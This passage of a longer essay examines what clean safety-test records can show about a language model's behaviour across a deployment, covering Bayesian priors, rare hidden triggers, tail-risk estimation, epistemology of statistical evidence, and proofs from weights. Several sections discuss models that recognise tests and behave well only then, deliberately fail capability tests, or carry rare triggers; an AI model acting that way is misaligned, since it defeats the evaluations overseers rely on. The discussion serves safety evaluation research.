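A Bayesian calculation does give a probability for the rate itself, but it needs a prior, which is a statement of how probable each possible rate was before the tests. The simplest prior is uniform and treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior for each rate by the chance of a clean record at that rate. After n passes, the probability density for p is (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that the next m requests also pass is the average of (1 − p)ᵐ over that distribution:

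∫₀¹ (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After 100,000 passed tests, the probability that the model passes the next request is 0.99999. The probability that it passes all of the next 100,000 is one half, because there are as many new requests as past tests. For the next billion, it is about one in 10,000. The same record therefore makes it nearly certain that the model will pass the next request, but very unlikely that it will pass every request in a deployment of that size.

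### Ultra-high reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Aviation rules require that a catastrophic failure condition in an airliner occur less than once in a billion flight hours. This limit is less extreme than it looks, because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

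They derive the counterpart of the formula above for software that runs continuously. If an observer begins with no real idea of the failure rate, and the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). The observer can therefore give only even odds that the program will run for another t₀ hours without failing. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 114,000 years.

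An observer with a better opinion of the program could make do with less testing, but most of their final confidence would then come from that opinion. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who wants to be 50% confident that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but who can test it for only a thousand. In one of their examples, this person must give the program a 45.8% chance before the test, and a thousand hours without failure raise that to 50%. Another prior from the same mathematical family, not among their examples, starts at 25% and also reaches 50%, but it puts much of its weight on extremely low failure rates from the start.

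Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running a single copy would wait an average of ten billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, the average wait would be 114 years.

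Finding and fixing faults does not remove the difficulty, because frequent faults show up first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to appear. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from one experimental program and estimated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so Littlewood and Strigini count failure-free running time from the last repair. A developer who retrains a model after each failure found by red-teaming has the same problem.

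Developers also cannot multiply the failure rates of several safeguards to get a combined rate unless the safeguards fail independently. If two programs each fail once in a million inputs and their failures are independent, both fail on the same input once in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested this assumption on 27 separately written versions of one program. Across a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard for all programmers to handle, and a prompt that misleads a model may also mislead the filter that checks its output.

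Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, since a developer can run many copies at once without waiting for requests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, acknowledge that faster computers have made very long test runs feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the "oracle", the method for deciding whether each output is correct, are reliable enough. Billions of tests would need a grader whose own errors were rarer than the failures it was meant to detect.

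The 1993 paper concludes that if engineers did build an ultra-reliable system, "we would not know of our achievement" until it had been in use for a very long time. Its authors deny ever setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They say the limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much confidence is wanted.

### The possibility that the rate is zero

A uniform prior gives no probability to a violation rate of exactly zero, and no number of passes can change that. It therefore does not suit a developer who thinks the model may have no tendency at all towards some kind of violation. Suppose the developer gives a probability of 0.01 to a rate of zero and spreads the other 0.99 uniformly over rates between 0 and 1. (A model that chooses its words partly by chance may never have a rate of strictly zero, so zero here stands for a rate too low to matter over the model's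 whole period of use.)

If the rate is zero, a clean record is certain. If the rate comes from the uniform part of the prior, the chance of n passes is the average of (1 − p)ⁿ over all rates, which is 1/(n + 1). After 100,000 passes, the probability that the rate is zero is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/100,001) ≈ 0.999.

The tests have turned a remote possibility into near certainty. But suppose the developer had instead given the 0.99 to a hidden trigger that occurs in one input in a billion and always causes a violation. A model with that trigger would pass 100,000 tests with a probability of about 0.9999, so the probability of a zero rate is now

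0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.010001.

The same record has changed almost nothing. A developer who started with the uniform prior on non-zero rates should now assign a probability of 0.999 to the model handling a billion requests without a violation. A developer who suspected the rare trigger should assign about 0.37.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it. If the two hypotheses are a zero failure rate and a trigger with frequency r, a clean record of n tests has a likelihood ratio of 1/(1 − r)ⁿ in favour of the zero rate. The table shows how 100,000 passes change the probability of a zero rate from a starting value of 0.01, for four trigger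 frequencies.

| Frequency of the trigger | Chance of 100,000 passes with the trigger present | Probability of a zero rate after the tests | Expected violations in a billion requests if the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.996 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.37 | 0.027 | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.90 | 0.011 | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.9999 | 0.010 | 1 |

A clean record of this length is strong evidence against triggers much more common than one in 100,000, but only weak evidence against rarer ones. The uniform prior gave such an impressive result because it had nearly excluded rare triggers in advance. If the rate is not zero, that prior gives only a one in 100,000 chance that it is below one in 100,000. Someone unsure even of the order of magnitude might spread the 0.99 probability of a non-zero rate evenly over the powers of ten from one in a trillion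 up to one. The same tests would then raise the probability of a zero rate from 0.01 to only about 0.018.

How strongly a run of passed tests supports safety therefore depends on how likely it was, before testing, that the system had faults with rare triggers. Such faults are common in conventional software. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Engineers can load a bridge beyond its normal stress to see how much margin it has, but software often fails on a particular combination of inputs while working perfectly on similar ones.

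A developer could base its prior for a new model on its record with earlier ones. If its last ten models all met the required standard and the new one resembles them, a calculation that starts from a uniform prior gives the new model an 11/12 probability of meeting it too. The remaining 1/12 chance of failure is high when the potential harm is catastrophic. Littlewood and Strigini think even the 11/12 figure is probably optimistic, because nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are. The developer would also have to know that the ten earlier models met the standard.

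### Failure rates and evidence of perfection

Bertolino and Strigini distinguish showing that a program rarely fails from showing that it has no faults at all. They call the probability that it has no faults the probability of perfection. Let P be that probability, and let θ be the program's failure rate per use if it does have faults. It then survives T uses without failing with probability

P + (1 − P)(1 − θ)ᵀ.

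As T grows, the second term shrinks towards zero while P stays the same. Bertolino and Strigini calculate the chance that each of three systems would never fail in service, assuming P is zero. An emergency shutdown system at a nuclear plant might face 60 demands in 30 years, and with a failure rate of one in 1,000 it would have a 94% chance of handling them all. A critical system on an airliner type might make 3.6 million flights, and even with a failure rate of one in ten million it would have a 70% chance of completing them without failure. For a car model that makes three billion trips, even a failure rate of one in a billion would give a 5% chance. If the probability of perfection were 90%, each system would have at least a 90% chance of never failing, however long it stayed in use.

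A language model that serves a billion requests is more like the car than the nuclear plant. That makes the absence claim attractive to a developer who cannot tolerate a single violation. The claim amounts to one of perfection about one kind of failure, and even moderate confidence in it would support the whole-deployment claim more strongly than a very low measured failure rate would.

Bertolino and Strigini accept such claims in principle, but only when separate evidence supports them. They find them plausible for very simple programs that someone has checked thoroughly, and for specific failures that a formal proof excludes. For most well-known software of their time, they thought the probability of perfection was negligible. A large language model is far from simple, so its developer would have to rely on some method of excluding the failure, and would need to know how often that method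 had missed faults in similar systems. Bertolino and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting such statistics, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found the situation little better for formal methods. Anyone who hopes to show by mechanistic interpretability that a model has no hidden disposition would likewise need a record of how often such explanations turn out to be wrong in order to estimate the probability of perfection.

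Testing is good at finding systems that are much worse than their makers believe. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket, for example, had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, and a single realistic test would have revealed it.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

OpenAI's deployment simulation, which replays old conversations with a new model, improves the realism of tests more than their number. It is still direct sampling, so the 3/n limit applies. But for failures common enough to appear in the sample, it produces a forecast that the developer can check after release. In a study of GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report that the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for categories of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Predicting the direction is easier than predicting the rate, but few safety tests produce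 any prediction that later use could prove wrong.

Jones and colleagues try to forecast failures that never appear in the test set. One response to a query shows only whether the model failed that time. The query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the bad behaviour, also shows how close the model is to failing. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every query in a test set of, say, 1,000.
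2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries. The score that one query in 100,000 should reach is the forecast for the worst query among 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, the upper ends of very different distributions take one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape.

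They tried the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their set-ups for this task, 72% were, and about a third of the forecasts were too low, which made the model look safer than it was. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, such as a particular recipe for chlorine gas, because sampling full responses takes much more computation. They also never extended a forecast by more than a factor of 1,000, while going from 100,000 tests to a billion requests takes a factor of 10,000. The line used to make the forecast depends on only the ten worst queries.

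Measuring small elicitation probabilities takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, without tricks to get around their training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely response, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

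To avoid drawing so many samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard statistical technique for rare events. They first push the model's activations along an "unsafe" direction, found much as Heidari and colleagues found the "evaluation" direction, to make a variant that often responds harmfully. A judge model marks each of the variant's responses to a request as harmful or not, and the researchers weight each result by the ratio of the response's probability under the original model to its probability under the variant. The average of the weighted results estimates how often the original would respond harmfully to that request.

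Suppose a harmful response has a probability of one in a million under the original model and one in a hundred under the variant. Its weight is one in 10,000. If it turns up five times in 500 samples from the variant, the estimate is 5 × 0.0001 / 500, or one in a million. The original model would almost certainly not have produced it in 500 attempts.

In the experiments, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The accuracy of much smaller estimates is less certain, because the researchers checked them against only 10,000 direct samples per request. The weighted estimate is correct on average if the variant can produce every response the original can. But if the variant very rarely produces some kind of harmful response that the original produces, most runs will miss it and give an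 estimate that is too low.

The estimates also depend heavily on wording. One request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, and Angell and colleagues estimated that the model Phi-4 would answer it harmfully about five times in a trillion. For the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings, which asked for "ways to belittle someone based on their gender", the estimate was 1.5 in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini's point that software can fail on one input and work on a similar one seems to hold for language models too, so a low estimate for one prompt is poor evidence about similar prompts.

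Importance sampling of this kind requires access to the model's weights, though not an explanation of what they do. Some researchers go further and try to estimate rare outputs from the internals without sampling them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that requires only the ability to send prompts and read responses. The program uses a small second model to help turn lists of random numbers into prompts. It sends 1,000 prompts to the model under test, scores the responses by severity and keeps the worst tenth. It then makes small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts, accepting a changed prompt only if the response is at least as severe as the cut-off for that tenth. This gives a new set of 1,000, and the program repeats the process until the responses reach the target severity.

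The probability of the target is the product of the fractions kept. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the target was a response of at least 20,000 tokens (words and word fragments). The program kept the worst tenth of the set three times, and 33.5% of the last set reached the target. The estimate, from 3,700 responses, is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3.4 in 10,000. For GPT-5.4 at its highest setting, the estimate was 1.3%.

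These figures are for excessively long responses. Eshra and colleagues also measured repetitive output in open models, but they did not measure harmful behaviour in any model. Their prompts are token strings that the program assembles from random numbers, and using a different second model sometimes changed the estimate a hundredfold. They therefore present the results as a way to compare models on a common set of prompts, and say that the figures do not show how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The averages agreed with direct sampling in the four set-ups they checked, but they did not check events that are much rarer.

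The procedure also requires severity to vary by degree. Response length does, so a prompt that produces a fairly long response can lead the search to one that produces a longer response. But if a hidden trigger has no effect until every character is in place, partly correct versions don't help the search find it.

### What the methods assume

To turn any of these estimates into a forecast for real use, a developer has to assume that later requests will resemble the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the two differ, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Angell and colleagues predicted the risk on unseen queries well, but they made both the test queries and the unseen ones by rewording the same 309 requests. Every method also relies on a judge or a scoring rule to recognise the failure. Every method except deployment simulation also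 assumes that rare behaviour can be predicted from common behaviour in some regular way, whether along a straight line, through a variant that fails in the same ways as the original, or through a series of increasingly severe responses.

They also assume that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Suppose a developer is comparing the hypothesis that the model has no harmful disposition with the hypothesis that it has one but recognises every test and behaves well in it. A clean record has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the record doesn't change the odds. If the developer gave the second hypothesis a 1% chance before testing, its chance is still 1% after 100,000 passes.

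More refined sampling does not help here. Importance sampling may correctly find that the model has almost no chance of responding harmfully to a prompt it recognises as a test. A forecast from the ten worst test queries may correctly predict the worst of a million more test queries. But neither estimate would apply to requests the model takes to be real.

The argument is weaker if recognition is imperfect. Suppose the model fails to recognise some tests and commits a violation on 1% of those. If it recognises 99% of tests, its chance of passing all 100,000 is only about one in 22,000, so a clean record is strong evidence against this hypothesis. If it recognises 99.99%, it passes them all about 90% of the time, so a clean record is almost no evidence against it (the likelihood ratio is 1.1). The value of a clean record therefore depends partly on how often real models recognise tests, which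 researchers have begun to measure. Using prompts from real use reduces the problem, but OpenAI notes on its alignment research blog that outside evaluators generally cannot get them. Williams and colleagues suggest that these evaluators start from public collections of conversations such as WildChat, although these do not fully represent a company's own traffic.

The likelihood ratio is one if the trigger for misbehaviour never occurs in the tests, even if the model does not recognise them as tests. Conversations recorded before a model's release cannot mention events that happen afterwards, so a model that misbehaved only on reading about such an event would pass every test that replayed those conversations. Once the event was in the news, the trigger might appear in thousands of requests a day.

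## Whether a clean test record is like holding a losing lottery ticket

A developer whose model has passed 100,000 tests has excellent odds on the next request, and a lottery player has excellent odds that her ticket will lose. Most people deny that the player knows it will lose. An argument that the developer does not know either goes like this:

1. The next request is like a ticket before the draw. The developer has not seen how the model will respond, and the request could be one of the rare ones that lead to a violation.
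2. The clean test record bears on that request only through the frequency of violations in the population it comes from.
3. Evidence that bears on a case only through a frequency does not give knowledge about that case, however low the frequency.
4. So the developer does not know that the model will pass the next request.

Philosophers who think that long odds alone can give knowledge will reject this argument. For everyone else, it depends on how much a model is like a lottery and how much having a test record is like knowing only the odds.

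### A lottery that may have no winner

A fair lottery is known to have a winning ticket, but a model may have no input on which it will break the rules. This matters because someone who knew of each losing ticket that it would lose could deduce the winning number, which is one reason to deny that people know their tickets will lose. That reason doesn't carry over to models, because a developer who knew of each request that the model would pass could not deduce anything so strange.

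But a ticket holder doesn't know before the draw that she will lose, even if the lottery has no guaranteed winner. When players choose their own numbers, many draws produce no jackpot winner. A win in such a lottery would still be an ordinary event, though it seldom happens. The developer therefore has to ask whether a violation would be an ordinary event in a model of this kind.

Language models are also more like lotteries than most machines are, because software usually picks their words partly at random. A prompt with a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful response will almost certainly pass a single test. So even after testing a prompt, the developer doesn't know how the model will respond to it next time.

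### Evidence about the model and about the request

The Blue Bus Company's market share would have been the same whichever bus had hit Jane. But a test record depends on the model tested, because that model's weights produced every response. If the model broke the rules once in 1,000 requests, the chance of 100,000 clean responses would be less than one in 10⁴³. The record is therefore causally connected to the model in the way Thomson wanted testimony to be connected to the fact it reports.

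The test record does not depend on how the model would respond to the untested request. If that request contained a hidden trigger, the earlier 100,000 responses would have been the same. The developer is like a guard who has watched prisoner 54 every day for a year and never seen him attack anyone. The guard has evidence about this man in particular, but did not see what he did on the morning of the riot. Similarly, the test record is individualized evidence about the model, but statistical evidence about how it will respond to the untested request.

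### Why induction differs from lottery odds

If frequencies never gave knowledge of an unexamined case, people would know very little about what they had not observed. *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio* (Adler 2005) begins from the fact that people know many things by inference from past observation, even though the belief that a given lottery ticket will lose is more likely to be right if the lottery is big enough.

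Adler's main example is a factory in which exactly one widget in every 1,000 is defective. Two inspectors have detectors. One plays video games, ignores his detector and stamps every widget "OK", so he is wrong once in 1,000 widgets. The other tests each widget carefully, but human slips and random disturbances give her an error rate of three in 1,000. The idle inspector offers to bet his manager, at even odds, on every widget the inspectors disagree about. On these figures, he would win about three bets in four.

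Adler nevertheless holds that only the careful inspector can know that a widget is sound. If it were defective, she would have noticed, while the idle inspector would have stamped it anyway. His method also has a fixed probability of error and guarantees one mistake in every 1,000 widgets. Adler calls the careful inspector merely fallible, because she could get a whole batch right and her mistakes come from interference with her method.

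The developer has not examined the next request, so she looks more like the idle inspector. But Adler also defends knowledge of things nobody has checked. Suppose Jim, who is young and healthy, says he will be in Tallahassee on Monday, and a friend knows on that basis that he will. It follows that Jim will not have a disabling heart attack first. The philosopher John Hawthorne compares this conclusion to a lottery proposition, because people hesitate to assert it outright. Adler replies that the friend's evidence about Jim's health, and the assumption that conditions will be normal, already supported the belief about the trip. Mentioning a heart attack draws attention to the possibility but does not weaken the evidence. Normal conditions do not exclude a lottery win, however, because a fair lottery normally gives each ticket a small chance of winning.

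Adler admits that "normal conditions" is vague, and the idea raises the same difficulty as the rubbish chute, since some healthy young people do have heart attacks. If his distinction holds, though, the developer needs background reasons to think that the model will respond properly to an untested request unless something goes wrong. With those reasons, she can know that it will respond properly. Frequencies from the test record would then be only part of her evidence.

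Adler also says that a deterministic system that occasionally malfunctions differs in design from an indeterministic one that gives the right output with very high probability. A language model that samples its words is indeterministic, so an unlikely choice of words can lead it to a harmful response without any malfunction.

### Isolated failures and chosen inputs

A few slices are good evidence about a whole loaf because the slices are alike. But prompts vary without limit, and developers have no general way to tell which ones a model will treat alike. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could raise the estimated risk enormously.

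Grote, Genin and Sullivan's *Reliability in Machine Learning* surveys other ways a model can test well and then fail. A model may learn a shortcut, a feature that goes with the right answer in the test data but not elsewhere. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background. It could score well on photographs where only the wolves stand on snow, and then misclassify a husky in the snow as a wolf.

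Networks can also fail on an input that looks the same as one they handle correctly. Researchers can alter an image so slightly that nobody sees the difference, and a network will misclassify it, often with a stated confidence above 99%. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, argues that nobody can put a number on how rare such images are in nature, because nobody has a suitable description of the space of possible natural images. Researchers have also found unaltered photographs that have the same effect.

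Isolated failures therefore seem to be normal for neural networks, at least for those people have studied closely. This weakens the comparison with Jim's trip. A developer who learns that her model failed on one odd prompt, after passing 100,000 others, has no reason to think that anything unusual happened to it, so the failure is more like a lottery win. This doesn't show that a particular model has a particular harmful disposition, but it removes the background assumption that would have let good odds amount to knowledge.

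Users can also choose their inputs. A lottery draw doesn't depend on who holds which ticket, but a person who wants instructions for a weapon can keep varying the request until the model provides them. The violation rate in expected use is a poor guide to that person's chance of success. Releasing a model can change the requests it receives, as people learn which tricks work and share them. Grote and colleagues call this kind of change performativity.

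### From rates to whole deployments

The lottery argument is weakest against the rate claim, because the record is direct evidence about the rate and would probably have been different if the rate were high. How much the developer can know depends on the figure she chooses. If the rate were one in 1,000 or higher, she would almost certainly have seen violations, so her belief that it is below one in 1,000 is sensitive in Nozick's sense. A belief that it is below one in a million is not sensitive, because if the rate were slightly higher than that, she would still have had a clean record about 90% of the time.

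A sceptic can reply that even the first belief rests on odds. Grote and colleagues point out that the statistical guarantee holds only before the sample is drawn, and that the sample drawn may turn out to be unrepresentative. But anyone who refuses to call the belief knowledge for this reason must say the same about most scientific findings based on random samples. A more practical worry is that if the developer tries several versions of a model on the same prompts and keeps the best, the result will make that version look better than it is. To keep the simple guarantee, she must choose the version first and use the test set once.

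Whether the developer can know that the model will respond harmlessly to the next request may depend on the request. Grote and colleagues report Stefan Buijsman's view that a method of forming beliefs needs to be reliable only across a local range of similar circumstances. If the next user asks for a pancake recipe, and the model has answered thousands of similar questions harmlessly, the developer might reasonably claim to know that it will do so again. She has much less basis for that claim if the request is unusual, or if all she knows about it is that it comes next. Even for the pancake recipe, she is assuming that the model groups requests roughly as people do.

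Even if we grant that she knows of each coming request that it will pass, she still does not know that they all will. Adler's careful inspector may know of every widget in a batch of 1,000 that her verdict on it is right, but if her errors are independent, the chance that she has made none is only about 5%. Small risks of error add up across requests in the same way. Suppose knowledge requires a risk of error no greater than one in 10,000. On the Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior, the record meets this standard for any single request and for the next ten together, but not for the next 11, let alone the next billion.

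The developer also cannot know a prediction that is false. If the model breaks the rules once in ten million requests, about a hundred of her billion predictions will be false, and she cannot tell which. A philosopher may conclude that she knew none of the predictions, or that she knew most of them but could not combine them into knowledge that all were true. Either way, she does not know that the whole deployment will go well.

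She could know it only by first knowing something general about the model that rules out violations on every request. The absence claim would rule out one kind of violation, if she also excluded chance failures that reflect no standing disposition. A clean record can strongly support such a claim if she already has good reason to doubt that the model has rare triggers, but the record does not supply that reason.

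### Lower bounds without upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a capability test can set a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. A model can do a task if some combination of prompt, tools and further training lets it succeed, and testers have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best combination. A model that has only some of the skills needed for a dangerous task may pick up the rest from material in its prompt.

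The gap is easier to close for misuse than for a model that acts on its own. To rule out misuse, evaluators need to find only what attackers could find. They can have advantages over attackers, such as versions of the model without safety training, or the freedom to train it further on dangerous tasks. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work in principle, although they judged the evaluations of 2024 not good enough. Attackers would catch up if they obtained the weights. A model acting on harmful aims of its own might use abilities that no human tester had managed to bring out. It might also fail tests on purpose. Further training on the task can counter this, but only where people have correct examples to train it on.

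Harmful aims are no easier to rule out. Testers sometimes set up a honeypot, a situation in which the model could do harm and apparently escape notice. If the model does harm, the testers have found misalignment, but if it doesn't, it may be well behaved or it may have recognised the test.

Two imaginary models show how much either kind of result depends on assumptions. The first is only a table of every test question with its correct answer. It passes a test of, say, biological knowledge but cannot answer any other question. The second detects every test question and sends it to a harmless component, while a dangerous component handles all other requests, so the test shows no sign of the model's dangerous ability. In both cases, an ordinary model could have produced the same outputs from the same inputs, so the inputs and outputs do not reveal the difference.

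Nobody thinks real models are built like this, and good test design makes both stories less plausible. A table could not contain questions that testers wrote after the developer finished training the model. The other model would have nothing to recognise if testers drew their prompts at random from real use. But these answers depend on how the testers chose the questions, as well as on the scores. The table also shows that a lower bound may be narrower than it looks, since success on one task does not establish a general skill. Barnett and Thiergart accept that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to another.

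### Trust without looking inside

Some philosophers think a person can be justified in relying on an algorithm without any explanation of how it works. Juan Durán has developed this idea as computational reliabilism. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) contrasts it with the view that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output only if they can show how the algorithm reached it. According to computational reliabilism, it is enough that the output came from a reliable algorithm, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time. The theory is mainly about scientific results such as a diagnosis. Applying it to safety means asking whether a reliable process led the developer to believe that the model's responses will be harmless.

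People recognise a reliable algorithm by what Durán calls reliability indicators. Some concern technical performance, such as accuracy in tests and careful handling of data. Others concern scientific practice, including the expertise of the people who build the algorithm and its fit with established theory. Others are social, such as debate and attempts by other researchers to repeat the results. Durán compares this to trust in a microscope, which rests on the laws of optics, the observer's skill and a scientific community able to judge the observer's reports.

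A clean test record is only one such indicator. In an earlier manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán called his theory frequentist, but the 2025 chapter treats reliability as a propensity, which is more than a track record. In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to sort identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". It scored about 0.95 on a standard measure of accuracy, and Durán uses it as an example of a good score that justifies nothing. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with random labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests the original had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán still considers it unreliable, because nothing in it connects facial features with any accepted theory of crime.

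Adler's idle inspector is a problem for this view. The inspector's method gives true verdicts 99.9% of the time, more often than his colleague's, but he does not know that any particular widget is sound. Durán could reply that the method, like the network for criminal faces, lacks other indicators. But if a more accurate method can justify belief less well than a less accurate one, then justification depends partly on something other than producing mostly true outputs.

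The philosopher Paul Humphreys objects that a single grave error can be enough to stop an algorithm from counting as reliable, even if such errors are too rare to affect its success rate. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, responds by distinguishing random errors from systematic ones. If a grave error does not recur when the algorithm is run again under similar conditions, it may have been "epistemic bad luck", and the algorithm can still count as reliable. If it recurs, some indicator was inadequate, incorrect or missing. For example, a face-recognition system that fails when people start wearing masks may still be reliable for uncovered faces.

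This test suits language models badly. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of giving a harmful response to a request, a second run will hardly ever reproduce that response, even though the probability is a stable property of the model. If one request in a hundred carried that risk, a billion requests would produce about a thousand such responses. Restricting the claim of reliability after an error is also too late if the first error is a catastrophe. Durán accepts that his rerun test is unsuitable for a case like the Ariane 5 rocket, and attributes the rocket's failure to incorrect indicators. Engineers had reused software from the Ariane 4 without properly checking it against the new rocket's flight path.

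Other critics doubt that the indicators work at present. Grote and colleagues note that a history of successful use and the trust of experts are informative only where a field has settled standards, and machine learning is disrupting those standards in the fields that adopt it. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that any judgement of reliability must consider the people involved and the ethical stakes. They add that a judgement meant to guide action must be justified relative to the person who makes it, which usually depends on institutions that divide up the work of checking.

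### Whether statistics can establish reliability

Scorzato goes further and argues that statistical analysis alone is not enough to assess a model's reliability. Statistics works well for errors whose distribution is known, but estimating systematic errors, such as those from a wrong model or badly selected data, requires further assumptions. For example, a success rate on test data predicts later success only if the data do not change in some important way. Infinitely many models also fit any finite set of data but make different predictions about the next case.

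In Scorzato's own lottery example, a crazy new theory correctly predicts the winning numbers of a national lottery and otherwise agrees with accepted science. Nobody would feel compelled to adopt the theory, even though its success was extremely improbable. Scorzato concludes that a prediction deserves trust only if the assumptions behind it do.

Scorzato argues that established sciences rely on few assumptions, which apply to a wide range of phenomena, and that scientists can usually state in measurable terms where those assumptions hold. A deep neural network starts from very general assumptions, but researchers do not know which details of its training affect the outcome, so they have to count all of them as assumptions, including billions of numerical values. Scorzato considers a model interpretable to the extent that people can state its assumptions simply. He thinks interpretability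 is a precondition for assessing a model's reliability, because without it, it is hard even to say what one is assessing.

This demand differs from asking for a mechanistic account, because Scorzato does not require anyone to follow a computation from input to output. A physicist's simulation may run through millions of operations that no expert could trace, but a few equations determine the result, and knowing those is enough. He would presumably accept a short set of rules that determined how a language model behaves, even if nobody understood most of its circuits.

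Scorzato shows that test results need support from assumptions, but he is less convincing when he argues that only interpretability can provide it. A developer who samples at random from current use has good reason to assume that the tests resemble current requests, whatever is happening inside the model, although that reason weakens as use changes. Durán's indicators might support other assumptions without evidence from inside the model. Scorzato also concedes that established science has no guarantee either, since Newton's laws passed every test for more than two centuries before physicists found that they do not always hold. He proposes judging assumptions by their simplicity because their reliability can't be checked directly, but simple assumptions can be false.

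He is also not sure that deep networks can meet his standard, since the flexibility that makes them successful may make them sensitive to countless details. He suggests, among other things, studying special cases that mathematicians can solve exactly, such as networks with infinitely wide layers.

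## Mathematical proof: deriving a model's behaviour from its weights

Test results support a claim about untested prompts only if those prompts resemble the tested ones, but a mathematical proof does not need that assumption. If a developer could prove from a model's weights that the model never breaks a certain rule on any input in a stated set, the result would cover rare triggers in that set as well as ordinary prompts, and it would hold whether or not the model recognised a test. Such a proof would be as strong as a mechanistic account can be, but so far researchers have produced them only for very small networks.

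### Checking every input

The simplest way to prove how a model behaves is to run it on every possible input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small networks to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can try them all. On average, the networks got 99.92% of them right. This is their true average accuracy rather than an estimate, because every input was tested.

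Checking every input quickly becomes impractical as inputs get longer. With 20 numbers instead of four, there are about 10³⁶ sequences, and Gross and colleagues calculate that checking them all would take about 10²¹ times the computation used to train the language model GPT-3. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token prompts. A proof about such a model would have to cover vast numbers of inputs at once, and its author would need to know something about how the model works.

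### How an explanation shortens the proof

The networks are one-layer transformers, a very simple version of the design behind most language models. Each has a single attention head, a component that gives every item in the input a weight and passes on a weighted average of information about the items. Gross and colleagues found that the head gives larger numbers more weight, with each increase of 1 multiplying the weight by about 3.4, and copies the most heavily weighted number to the output. In the sequence 20, 4, 9, 17, the number 20 gets about 41 times the weight of 17, so it mostly determines the output.

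They turn this explanation into a proof by devising a calculation on the network's weights and proving that, for any network of this design, the result never exceeds the network's true accuracy. If the calculation gives a number b for a particular network, that network must answer at least a fraction b of all inputs correctly. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a verifier program V(θ, E), which takes the weights θ and an explanation E and returns a worst-case bound on performance.

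One of the proofs uses the fact that the head's output is a weighted average. Consider the sequences that contain 20, end in 17 and otherwise use only 20, 17 and at most one of 4 and 9. Gross and colleagues prove that if the network is right on all of these, it must also be right on 20, 4, 9, 17, because at least one of the simpler sequences gives a result that is at least as bad. They therefore need to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. This takes about four million times less computation than checking every sequence, and it proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

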